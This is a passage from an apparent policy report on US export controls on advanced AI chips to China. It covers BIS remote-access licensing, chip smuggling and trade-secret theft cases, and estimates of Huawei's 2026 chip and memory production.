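An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among several of its sites. BIS counts "linked data centres" together if they share resources and work as a single system, even if they are connected only digitally. But it does not add up what a Chinese company rents from unconnected operators.

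The provision also covers indirect use. If a Singaporean company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, BIS counts this as access by the Chinese company. An operator that bought its chips for permitted customers also needs a licence if it later rents more than the limit to Chinese customers, even if it had no part in importing the chips. BIS treats this change of use as a new transfer of the chips. It treats foreign-made servers that contain restricted chips the same way.

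Suppliers must find out who uses the data centres they sell to. They have to collect each data centre's records of the checks it makes on its users, including whether Chinese owners control any of them directly or indirectly. If the data centre refuses or cannot answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier resolves the problem before shipping. This gives an honest data centre a strong reason to keep good records, because it may not get more chips otherwise.

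Data centres that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those without one may "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that BIS does not say which prohibition the licence would lift. The threat of losing access to Nvidia's next generation of chips may matter more than any fine, at least to operators that intend to expand.

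BIS exempts computing that an operator provides only for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts to show a user. The operator must report the arrangement, and the exemption excludes any system that also generates text, images or other new content. The exemption could help the Chinese shopping and video platforms that run recommender systems abroad, if they keep those systems on separate capacity from their generative AI.

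#### Licences for five more countries

Under a separate provision, suppliers now need a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS considers each country's export controls and cooperation on enforcement when it reviews an application. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports on the chips, users and destinations, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

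This would have hindered the routes in the Earthmade and Super Micro cases, in which the servers first went to countries that needed no licence. It also favours American cloud companies in the region over local ones. But American operators still need a licence to rent large amounts of computing at sites abroad to Chinese companies.

| Data centre operator | Licence to receive AI chips? | Licence to provide over 12 million TPP to Chinese companies? |
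|---|---|---|
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes |
| American company in Malaysia | No, but the supplier reports monthly | Yes |
| German company in Germany | No | Yes |
| American company in the United States | No | No |

The last row shows a surprising gap in the rule. Chips that stay in the United States have not been exported, so the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting them. The US government can monitor an American data centre more easily than one in Johor, but the Chinese company gets the same computing power from either.

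#### Doubts about the rule's legal basis

BIS argues that some of the older rentals were also illegal. It now interprets the 2023 phrase "for an entity" to include chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power, and it tells companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". They are hard to reconcile with BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014, and a company that relied on that advice would have a reasonable defence.

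BIS may also lack the power to regulate rentals at all. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it that power, but Congress has not passed the bill. A data centre challenging the rule in court could cite that support as evidence that existing law is not enough. BIS has tried to reduce this problem by basing most of the rule on the movement and use of the chips, which it clearly can regulate to some extent, though treating a change of customer at a foreign data centre as a transfer stretches the usual meaning of the word.

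Few operators may want to test this, because they depend on BIS for future chips. BIS has also said that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and could respond with import restrictions or further licence requirements.

The cost to Southeast Asia could be substantial. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, and the S&P analyst says Chinese companies rent much of the region's large-scale capacity. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could still allow much of this business to continue.

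Renting had given Chinese companies a legal way to use the best chips. If BIS refuses most applications, some of the demand will probably move back to smuggling. The new licence requirements make it harder to buy chips through Southeast Asia, but dealers can look for another country where no licence is required.

### What checks can detect

In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say that the defendants set up thousands of non-working dummy servers where the Southeast Asian company was supposed to be storing the real ones. Super Micro's auditors saw some of them in August 2025, and the defendants later prepared some of the same dummies for a Commerce Department inspector. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels will miss such a substitution. Inspectors could instead check whether a random sample of servers can run a calculation, but this takes longer and requires the customer to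 have the servers installed and powered.

Inspections before a sale have limits too. Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people in August 2026 in a case involving 130 Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips, some of which allegedly went to China. Nvidia and Super Micro staff had visited the planned site, but a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch allegedly hid that the rented space was too small for the servers. UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* reports that one defendant, who worked for the company that provided the space, denies any crime. Customs officials disrupted the plan by demanding an export permit for the last 56 servers.

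Location checks could show where chips are between visits. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, which signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the round trip takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip from a server in Singapore takes three milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 300 kilometres. For a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, it would take at least 26 milliseconds.

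A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, though the area within 300 kilometres of Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. A slow reply is much weaker evidence that a chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause it. If there is no reply, the chip could be in China, switched off or behind a strict firewall. A data centre where hundreds of chips stop replying in the same week would still be an obvious place to send an inspector.

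Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had developed optional software of this kind, which smugglers would presumably not install. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have location verification and sellers to report suspected diversion to BIS. The bill was still a proposal in March 2026, when Jacobs reported in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers* that industry leaders doubted such measures would stop the trade. The November rule relies instead on licences, records and customer checks.

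| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspection | Missing servers, and dummies if the inspector runs them | Servers that leave after the visit, and remote users |
| Customer and ownership records | Chinese parent companies and subsidiaries that appear in the records | Owners and users that somebody has hidden |
| Location verification | Chips that have moved far away or stopped replying | Who is using a chip, and older chips that lack the feature |
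| Taking a finished chip apart | Which foundry made the dies | Diversion that has not yet led to a product on the market |

Location verification would not help control rented computing, because the chips are where they are supposed to be. BIS depends instead on the data centre's records of its customers. An operator can see how many chips each customer uses and for how long, which would reveal a large training run but may not reveal who will receive the trained model.

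Investigators also need help from other countries. Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* (2026) reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry has complained of limited cooperation from Super Micro in its inquiry, while the company says it has been responsive. The ministry has also accused the US Justice Department and the FBI of doing little to help despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

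## How technical know-how escapes

Smuggling and renting only get a Chinese company chips that somebody else has made. If its own engineers could make equally good chips and chipmaking machines, export controls would matter much less. Governments can stop servers at a border more easily than knowledge, which an engineer can carry in memory. But much of what chipmakers know is hard to pass on, even to an eager learner.

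### What the documents leave out

A thief can copy some technical knowledge, such as circuit designs, software and recipes, in minutes. A recipe lists the steps for making a chip and the settings for each one. The Samsung memory recipe at the centre of several Korean trials has about 600 steps, according to iXBT's *Кража века в мире чипов* (2026), and such documents can include temperatures, pressures and the equipment to use.

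Know-how is practical knowledge of how to make something work. Much of it is tacit, meaning that experienced people have it but have never written it down and perhaps couldn't. It includes knowing how to raise the yield, calibrate two machines of the same model to give the same result, and notice that a part is about to fail. A recipe lists the settings that worked on its owner's machines, and another plant has to adjust them for its own.

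Small errors matter because there are so many steps. Suppose a process has 600 steps and each one spoils the same small fraction of chips.

| Chips that survive each step | Chips that work after 600 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 94% |

A newcomer that gets every step 99% right produces almost no chips it can sell, and the recipe doesn't show which steps to improve. Its engineers have to make a change and inspect the finished wafers, which typically take two to three months to pass through a plant. They can test many changes at once and check some steps separately, but they still get only four to six full rounds of results a year.

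Experienced manufacturers usually need three to five years to take a new DRAM process from development to an acceptable yield, according to iXBT, and newcomers need longer. A stolen process recipe saves some of that time by ruling out expensive dead ends. The thief still needs the chip's layout and the design of its transistors and capacitors, though engineers can work out some of this by taking finished chips apart.

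### Hiring people who have done it before

A company can acquire some tacit knowledge by hiring the people who have it. Liang Mong-song, for example, has taken his knowledge to two of TSMC's competitors. He joined TSMC in 1992 and helped it overtake IBM at the 130-nanometre generation, but TSMC did not promote him, according to The Asia Business Daily's *TSMC's Traitor, From Samsung's Mercenary to China's Semiconductor Hero*. He resigned in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011.

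TSMC sued Liang, partly because Samsung's chips had come to resemble its own in seven key areas of the process. In 2015 Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from disclosing TSMC's secrets and from working for Samsung until the end of that year, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015). By then Samsung was making 14-nanometre chips, having started before TSMC made its equivalent but a year after Intel. Samsung had plenty of engineers and the same kinds of machines as TSMC, so it was well placed to use whatever Liang knew.

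Liang became joint chief executive of SMIC in late 2017. Three years later he threatened to resign in a letter that he then withdrew. He wrote that he and more than 2,000 engineers had developed five generations of technology, from 28 to 7 nanometres, work that would have taken an average company more than ten years, according to Wccftech's *SMIC & Chinese Pursuit of Latest 5nm Chip Process Will Be Gutted*. Production lagged well behind development. The 28- and 14-nanometre generations together made up 9% of SMIC's sales in 2020, and its annual report did not mention 7 nanometres, according to Wccftech's *SMIC Bought Disgruntled Chief $3 Million Housing Unit Before His Protest*.

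Two Chinese startups, HSMC and QXIC, hired executives and hundreds of engineers from TSMC between 2017 and 2019 and tried to start with 14-nanometre chips. Neither made one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions*. HSMC ran out of money before it finished its buildings, so its failure doesn't show what its engineers could have done in a working plant. Liang, by contrast, took over at SMIC when it had been making chips for more than 15 years.

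China has also recruited people who understand EUV machines. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a campaign that began in 2019 and offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. Recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers were prime targets because they knew a lot and faced fewer professional constraints than current staff. One recruit to a secret project in Shenzhen received an identity card with a false name and found former ASML colleagues there using aliases.

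### Theft and what the thieves got from it

In September 2016 a Samsung engineer named Park allegedly copied by hand the company's recipe for 18-nanometre DRAM onto 12 pages and smuggled them out, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Ex-Samsung employee's chip leak sentence cut on appeal*. The recipe went to CXMT, which had started up that year. Jeon, one of several Samsung employees who moved to CXMT, testified that its then chief executive had demanded such documents from Korean staff and threatened to report them to the Korean government if they refused.

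Jeon received about 2.9 billion won (roughly $2 million) from CXMT over six years. Jeon was sentenced to seven years in prison, which an appeal court reduced to five. A colleague, Kim, was sentenced to six years and four months. Reuters' *S. Korea Charges 10 with Leaking DRAM Technology to China's CXMT* (2025) reports that prosecutors indicted ten people in December 2025 over leaks to CXMT, which prosecutors said had helped China develop HBM.

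CXMT took much longer to use the technology than it had allegedly planned. Prosecutors described a schedule in which it would finish development in July 2017 and make 10,000 wafers a month from August 2018, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM*. CXMT began mass production in 2019 with a less advanced 22-nanometre process and reached 18 nanometres in 2023. Samsung had started making 18-nanometre DRAM in 2016, the same year CXMT allegedly got the recipe, so CXMT still needed about seven years to catch up with that one generation.

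The recipe may also have helped CXMT with its 22-nanometre process. CXMT reached mass production three years after its founding, which is fast for a newcomer. SamMobile (2025) puts Samsung's loss from the leak at about 5 trillion won. Any such figure depends on how long CXMT would have needed without the recipe, which nobody can observe.

Stolen software is easier to use because it runs as well on the thief's computers as on the owner's. ASML sells software that adjusts a chip pattern to allow for distortions in printing. In 2015, six former ASML employees took information about it to XTAL, a Californian startup, according to eeNews Europe's *ASML wins punitive damages in Chinese IP theft case*. ASML's lawyer said in court that XTAL and the Beijing company Dongfang Jingyuan were essentially the same, according to an account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Zongchang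 Yu, a former ASML engineer, had founded the two companies a month apart.

ASML won the case, but XTAL filed for bankruptcy a month after the jury's verdict. The final judgment was $845 million, based mainly on the research costs XTAL had saved. ASML (2019) expected to own XTAL's intellectual property but not to collect the money. Yu continues to work in Beijing with government support, according to Reuters.

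The theft of Google's AI chip secrets seems to have achieved much less. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 500 confidential files about the company's TPU and GPU systems and the software that runs them, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. He then founded a company in China that planned to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage counts in August because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

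Ding received a prison sentence one day short of a year. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. For trade-secret theft, that range depends largely on the financial loss, so prosecutors had probably not proved a large one. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Ding is appealing. Even with a complete TPU design, his company would have needed a foundry willing to make the chip and memory for it.

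### Suppliers and their engineers

Toolmakers have a commercial reason to want their customers' secrets, because machines that suit a customer's process sell better. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary and, from late 2023 to mid-2025, repeatedly asked engineers still at TSMC for confidential information about etching equipment in its 2-nanometre process, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its machines and win more orders from TSMC.

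TSMC discovered the leak itself and reported it. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years and three TSMC employees to between two and six. It also fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $4.7 million). Tokyo Electron said in 2025 that it had found no evidence that the information had reached anyone else. If the information had spread, the beneficiary might well have been Japanese, since Tokyo Electron has links to Rapidus, a state-backed company that hopes to compete with TSMC at 2 nanometres.

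Secrets can also leak from suppliers to a chipmaker. In the Kim case, prosecutors accused employees at Samsung's suppliers of helping to take equipment designs as well as process data, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Samsung engineer handed 6-year jail sentence in South Korea over China leak*. A toolmaker's service engineers also legally teach customers a good deal, because customers pay them to get machines working.

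### Licences and partnerships

CXMT got much of its basic technology from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. According to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), CXMT's managers once claimed to have 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. In December 2019, CXMT also licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents from the company that had bought them. CXMT was already producing memory by then, so the licence probably gave it more protection from lawsuits than new know-how.

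One of Qimonda's best ideas was to bury the wordline, the wire that switches a memory cell's transistor on and off, in a trench. This shrinks the cell from 8F² to 6F², where F is roughly the width of the smallest line in the design, so a chip of the same size can hold a third more cells. But the documents described a 46-nanometre process that its owner had abandoned. CXMT hired Karl-Heinz Kuesters, who had spent 24 years at Qimonda and its parent companies and could explain which design choices to keep and how to take a cell from the laboratory to mass production.

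Wang and colleagues think that people like Kuesters, and Chinese engineers returning from foreign companies, contributed more to CXMT's later progress than the documents did. That seems right, since CXMT has moved several generations beyond anything Qimonda made. TrendForce relays a Korean newspaper's claim that 35% of CXMT's engineers are South Korean, but this looks far too high, as Wang and colleagues mention reports of dozens. Learning was also expensive. CXMT did not make an annual profit until 2025, by which time it had accumulated losses of 36.65 billion yuan, and its newest memory still costs over 30% more per bit to make than its rivals'.

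A partnership can transfer know-how faster because engineers from both companies work on the same process, but it can also transfer stolen technology. Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese startup, hired the Taiwanese foundry UMC to develop a DRAM process. Tom's Hardware states that Jinhua stole Micron's technology with UMC's help. UMC pleaded guilty in a US court in 2020, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. The acquittal made little difference to Jinhua's business, because BIS had put the company on the Entity List in 2018 and it could not develop the process further without American machines.

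### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

The secret project in Shenzhen used recruits from ASML and parts from ASML's machines to build a prototype EUV machine. It completed the prototype in early 2025, according to Reuters, which relied largely on two people with knowledge of the project. Huawei coordinates the wider effort, which involves thousands of engineers. The team first tried to match the size of ASML's machine, which is about as big as a school bus. When that failed, it built one many times larger to get more power, and the prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor.

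ASML's machines fire a laser at molten tin 50,000 times a second, which turns the tin into a plasma hot enough to emit EUV light, and then focus the light with mirrors. In December 2025, the Chinese prototype could generate EUV light but had not yet made a chip. Its main weakness was its optics. A research institute in Changchun had got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement, and the team struggled to obtain any comparable to Zeiss's.

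About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components of EUV and older DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component gets a bonus. The work teaches the graduates how the parts fit together, and the footage gives the project a record of it. Disassembly is less useful for mirrors, because a finished mirror doesn't show how its maker polished it. Two people told Reuters that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans.

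Most of the publicly announced progress since then has been on components. In autumn 2026, a Chinese startup showed a 15-watt light source that can run nonstop for more than 100 hours, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). But commercial machines need hundreds of watts. The startup grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua University and says 90% of its device is Chinese-made. In October, Huawei's Richard Yu confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026).

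Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a viable EUV machine within ten years. The people close to the Shenzhen project considered 2030 realistic, but they meant for the first working chips, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict. China could make a few chips in 2030 and still be years away from a machine that a chipmaker would want.

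Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University said that China had announced a DUV machine years ago and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production. Li (2026) reports in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China did begin producing its own immersion DUV machines this year. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* that the flagship Chinese DUV machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. If so, China can build only as many of these machines as it can find lenses for, until its own optics improve.

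### The defences and what they cost

Since October 2022, American citizens, permanent residents and companies have needed a US licence to help make advanced chips at plants in China, even if they use no American goods. The rule covers plants that make logic chips at about 16 nanometres or below, DRAM at 18 nanometres or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. In 2023 BIS exempted individuals who work for companies based in the United States or allied countries, so an American at ASML can service a machine in China if the other rules allow it.

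Chinese companies quickly lost some American staff because of this rule. But it doesn't apply to a Dutch citizen, or to a Chinese engineer who worked for ASML in the Netherlands, so it probably did little to hinder the Shenzhen project. The rule also made some people choose between their job and their US citizenship. Gerald Yin, who founded the Chinese toolmaker AMEC after a career in Silicon Valley, gave up his citizenship and stayed with AMEC.

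Taiwan and South Korea rely more on criminal law. The case against Tokyo Electron's subsidiary was the first against a company under the part of Taiwan's National Security Act that protects "national core key technologies". South Korea's Supreme Court significantly widened criminal liability for industrial espionage in February 2026. Long sentences should deter people who want to keep living in these countries, but they have less effect on people who have already left, such as Park, who is the subject of an Interpol notice.

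In 2026 the United States also began to use sanctions against foreigners who profit from stolen trade secrets. The first case, in February, concerned a Russian broker, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). By October the State Department had sanctioned Ding's business network. Sanctions can reach foreign companies that courts cannot, but they are imposed after those companies already have the information.

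Non-compete terms delay an engineer's move to a rival, and the delay is useful because process knowledge goes out of date. Chinese companies use them too. When a senior SMIC engineer resigned, the company barred him from working for competitors for 12 months, and he lost shares worth 9.3 million yuan, according to EqualOcean. California generally refuses to enforce non-competes, and many economists think this helped Silicon Valley by letting engineers take ideas from one company to the next. A strict non-compete also makes a job less attractive.

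ASML limits information about EUV to selected employees, and Huawei keeps its own chip teams isolated from each other. An engineer who knows only one part of a process can't give away the rest. But chip faults often appear hundreds of steps after the mistake that caused them, so engineers who aren't allowed to discuss each other's work will take longer to find the cause.

Suspecting a whole group of people can harm a country more than a leak would. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist at Caltech, on suspicion of communism. It let him go to China in 1955, where he led the country's missile development. The Dutch government now plans to screen personnel at research institutions. Screening might catch a few people who intend to steal, but treating Chinese-born engineers as suspects may make them more willing to listen to a recruiter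 from Huawei.

Hundreds of chip professionals have moved from Taiwan to mainland China, according to the South China Morning Post's *Are Taiwan's job-hopping chip engineers traitors or patriots?* Better treatment might persuade some to stay. Liang's career suggests that TSMC might have protected itself better by promoting him than it did by suing him.

### How long SMIC took

If leaks decided who catches up, SMIC should have gained on TSMC each time it acquired a large amount of know-how, which it did often. Its founder hired a team of engineers from TSMC in 2000, according to Verdict. In 2009 a Californian jury found that SMIC had misused TSMC's trade secrets, and SMIC settled by agreeing to give TSMC $200 million and a stake of about 10% in SMIC. The dates below are approximate because companies announce production at different stages.

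| Generation | TSMC in production | SMIC in production | Gap | Outside help for SMIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 2004 | 2006 | 2 years | TSMC engineers and trade secrets |
| 65 nm | 2006 | 2010 | 4 years | The same |
| 45/40 nm | 2008 | 2012 | 4 years | IBM's 45-nanometre process, under a licence from 2007 |
| 28 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 4 years | Cooperation with Qualcomm, a customer |
| 16/14 nm | 2015 | 2019 | 4 years | Joint research with Qualcomm and the Belgian institute imec from 2015; Liang from 2017 |
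| 7 nm | 2018 | 2021 for the first chips, 2023 for phones | 3 to 5 years | Liang |

SMIC's lag behind TSMC doubled while it had TSMC's secrets, then stayed at about four years. Even after legally obtaining IBM's process, SMIC needed around five years to produce chips in quantity. Liang's arrival is the best evidence that one person can speed up a chipmaker's progress, because SMIC made its first 7-nanometre chips only two years after its first 14-nanometre ones. But those were simple chips for mining Bitcoin, and a phone processor, which was harder to make, took two more years.

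Without outside help, SMIC would probably have fallen further behind, since each generation is harder than the last. UMC and GlobalFoundries both stopped developing leading-edge processes around 2018 because of the cost, although they could buy any machine. SMIC overtook them with outside help and a government willing to pay for chips that no ordinary investor would have financed.

Machines matter more beyond 7 nanometres. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV, so SMIC could follow with the DUV machines it already had. But TSMC has used EUV for every generation since, and knowing how to run an EUV machine is of little use to a company that cannot get one. In 2021 Chiang Shang-yi, another TSMC veteran, left SMIC after less than a year as vice chairman. The company had failed to obtain advanced machines, according to Wccftech's *China's Top Chipmaker SMIC Loses Vice Chairman*.

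## China's substitute chips and memory

SMIC can make 7-nanometre processors without EUV machines, but Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and plants that can package it with the processors. Since the 2024 controls on HBM, memory seems to have limited Huawei's output more than processors have.

### The scarcest part sets the output

The number of AI chips a country can assemble is the smallest of three quantities:

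- good processor dies (wafers × dies per wafer × yield), divided by the dies in each chip
- memory stacks, divided by the stacks in each chip
- the number of chips that its packaging plants can handle

Some chips fail during packaging, so the final output is that smallest number multiplied by the packaging yield.

In February 2026, AI Frontiers published a forecast that Chinese companies would make about 7 million units of HBM in 2026. At eight units per chip, that is enough for 875,000 chips. With a packaging yield of 70%, about 610,000 of them would work.

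AI Frontiers calls these units "dies", but the calculation only makes sense if they are stacks, since a memory die is a single layer of a stack. If each stack had eight layers, 7 million dies would make 875,000 stacks, and China would have only about 77,000 working chips.

To see how the limit can move, suppose China also had enough good processor dies for 1.5 million chips and could package 1.2 million.

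| Change | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Chips packaging allows | Working chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500,000 | 875,000 | 1,200,000 | 612,500 |
| Twice as many dies | 3,000,000 | 875,000 | 1,200,000 | 612,500 |
| Twice as many stacks | 1,500,000 | 1,750,000 | 1,200,000 | 840,000 |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 1,500,000 | 875,000 | 1,200,000 | 787,500 |

Extra dies don't raise output in this case because memory is the limit. Doubling the memory supply raises output by only 37%, because packaging then becomes the limit. Improving the packaging yield helps a lot because each failed chip can waste eight good memory stacks.

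Huawei may have had more dies than it had memory for in 2025. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could get as many as 1.5 million dies that year, enough for 750,000 two-die chips, but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000 because it didn't have enough HBM. Epoch AI now estimates Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, which would mean that it had much more stockpiled and smuggled memory than SemiAnalysis thought.

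### Processors from SMIC

Huawei's main AI chip in 2026 is the Ascend 950. SMIC makes the chip's processor dies on a process called N+3, which analysts place between the 7- and 5-nanometre classes. According to Epoch AI, N+3 fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030 because both companies will improve.

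The Ascend 950 has a lower total processing performance (TPP) than Huawei's 2025 chip, the 910C, many of whose dies came from TSMC. McGuire suggests this apparent step backwards could mean Chinese plants are struggling to make powerful chips in quantity. Similarly, Epoch AI says Huawei reduced each of the chip's two dies from about 665 to 400 square millimetres probably because large dies are more likely to contain a defect.

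If defects are spread evenly, the yield is roughly e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. SMIC doesn't publish its defect rate, so suppose it is 0.2 per square centimetre.

| Die area | Dies per wafer | Yield | Good dies | Two-die chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² | about 80 | 26% | 21 | 10 or 11 |
| 400 mm² | about 143 | 45% | 64 | 32 |

A 910C has about 80% of an H100's TPP and a 950 about 50%. With these yields, a wafer of the smaller dies would provide nearly twice as much total processing power, although each chip is weaker. That trade is sensible for a company with an unreliable process and few wafers.

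SMIC's chips are still expensive. Its 5-nanometre-class process costs 40% to 50% more than TSMC's and has about a third of the yield, according to an Asia Society essay. Each good die costs more than four times as much as TSMC's if the extra cost is per wafer, but only 40% to 50% more if that figure already includes the losses from low yield.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC wants to increase its 7- and 5-nanometre capacity fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and reach 500,000 by 2030. That implies a starting capacity of about 20,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Making them would take around 2,800 wafers a month at 32 chips per wafer. Even if only a fifth of the dies worked, it would take 6,200, less than a third of SMIC's starting capacity.

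This supports Epoch AI's view that processors are not the main constraint, but these production lines must also make phones and other products. The 950PR, the cheaper version of the 950, apparently doesn't use HBM, yet Tom's Hardware still expects Huawei's target of 750,000 to fall short of demand. Something other than HBM must be limiting production of that version, perhaps a lower yield than in these examples.

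### Memory from CXMT

CXMT has found HBM much harder to make than ordinary DRAM. It had planned to begin mass production of HBM3 in the first half of 2026, but by April its orders for materials were only large enough for samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*. It has since turned to the next generation, HBM3E. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the Beijing company Cambricon are testing samples and could use HBM3E in products in 2027.

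In October, people familiar with CXMT's plans said the company would start limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its output was usable. SK Hynix's yield is about 70%, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. One of the people said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 in tests.

Small errors compound across the layers of a stack, as they do across the steps of a chipmaking process. If one bad layer ruins an eight-layer stack, CXMT's 25% yield means it gets about 84% of the layers right. SK Hynix needs to get about 96% right for a 70% yield.

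CXMT also has to use nearly three times as much DRAM as SK Hynix for each good HBM stack. It could sell that DRAM unstacked during a severe memory shortage, so making HBM means giving up a lot of profitable sales.

*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. AI Frontiers' forecast of 7 million stacks therefore looks far too high. Epoch AI thinks that CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese memory company, will supply enough HBM for about 240,000 of Huawei's chips this year. Even with eight stacks per chip and a packaging yield of 70%, those chips would need fewer than 3 million stacks.

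Huawei has adapted its chips to the memory it can get. The Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same processors but different memory. The 950DT's memory transfers 4 terabytes a second, while the 950PR's transfers 1.6, half as much as the older 910C's. Huawei describes the memory in both as its own kind of HBM and hasn't said who makes it. But a purported photograph of the 950PR shows the memory too far from the processors for HBM, and Epoch AI thinks it is more like the cheaper memory used in phones, which CXMT already makes in large quantities.

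Fast memory helps most while a model writes its answer. It matters less earlier, when the model processes the user's whole request at once and does a lot of calculation for each byte it reads. Huawei designed the 950PR to process requests and the 950DT to write answers and train models, so it can save its scarce HBM for the chips that benefit most.

The shortage has also raised prices. By September Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The price of the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to over 80,000, according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio*. Chinese chipmakers increasingly buy HBM on the grey market, where it often costs several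 times what buyers elsewhere pay.

A Chinese customer may still find the 950DT a good deal. Mainland sellers were asking 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, or about 750,000 yuan per H200. That is three times the price of a 950DT for twice the processing power. The server price includes other components, and Nvidia's software is better, but the difference is large.

### Chinese chipmaking machines

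SMIC and CXMT will need more machines to expand. Chinese toolmakers supplied 35% of China's market in 2025, up from 25% in 2024 and 10% to 15% before the controls, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. They provide 40% of China's etching and deposition machines. Naura, one of the largest Chinese toolmakers, reportedly supplies 60% of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces SMIC uses in its 28-nanometre production.

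These averages probably overstate how close China is to equipping an advanced plant by itself. CSIS thinks the gains come mainly from plants that make older chips. A plant also needs every kind of machine, so good Chinese etching tools don't help much if the plant can't get lithography machines. But the Chinese etching tools do reduce what the United States and Japan can achieve by restricting etching tools alone.

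### What Huawei can make in 2026

Epoch AI has published the most detailed estimate of Huawei's production. It lists each chip by where its memory comes from.

| Chip | Memory | Number in 2026 | Processing power in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | about 380,000 |
| 910C | Samsung stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | about 340,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | about 120,000 |
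| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | about 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | about 880,000 |

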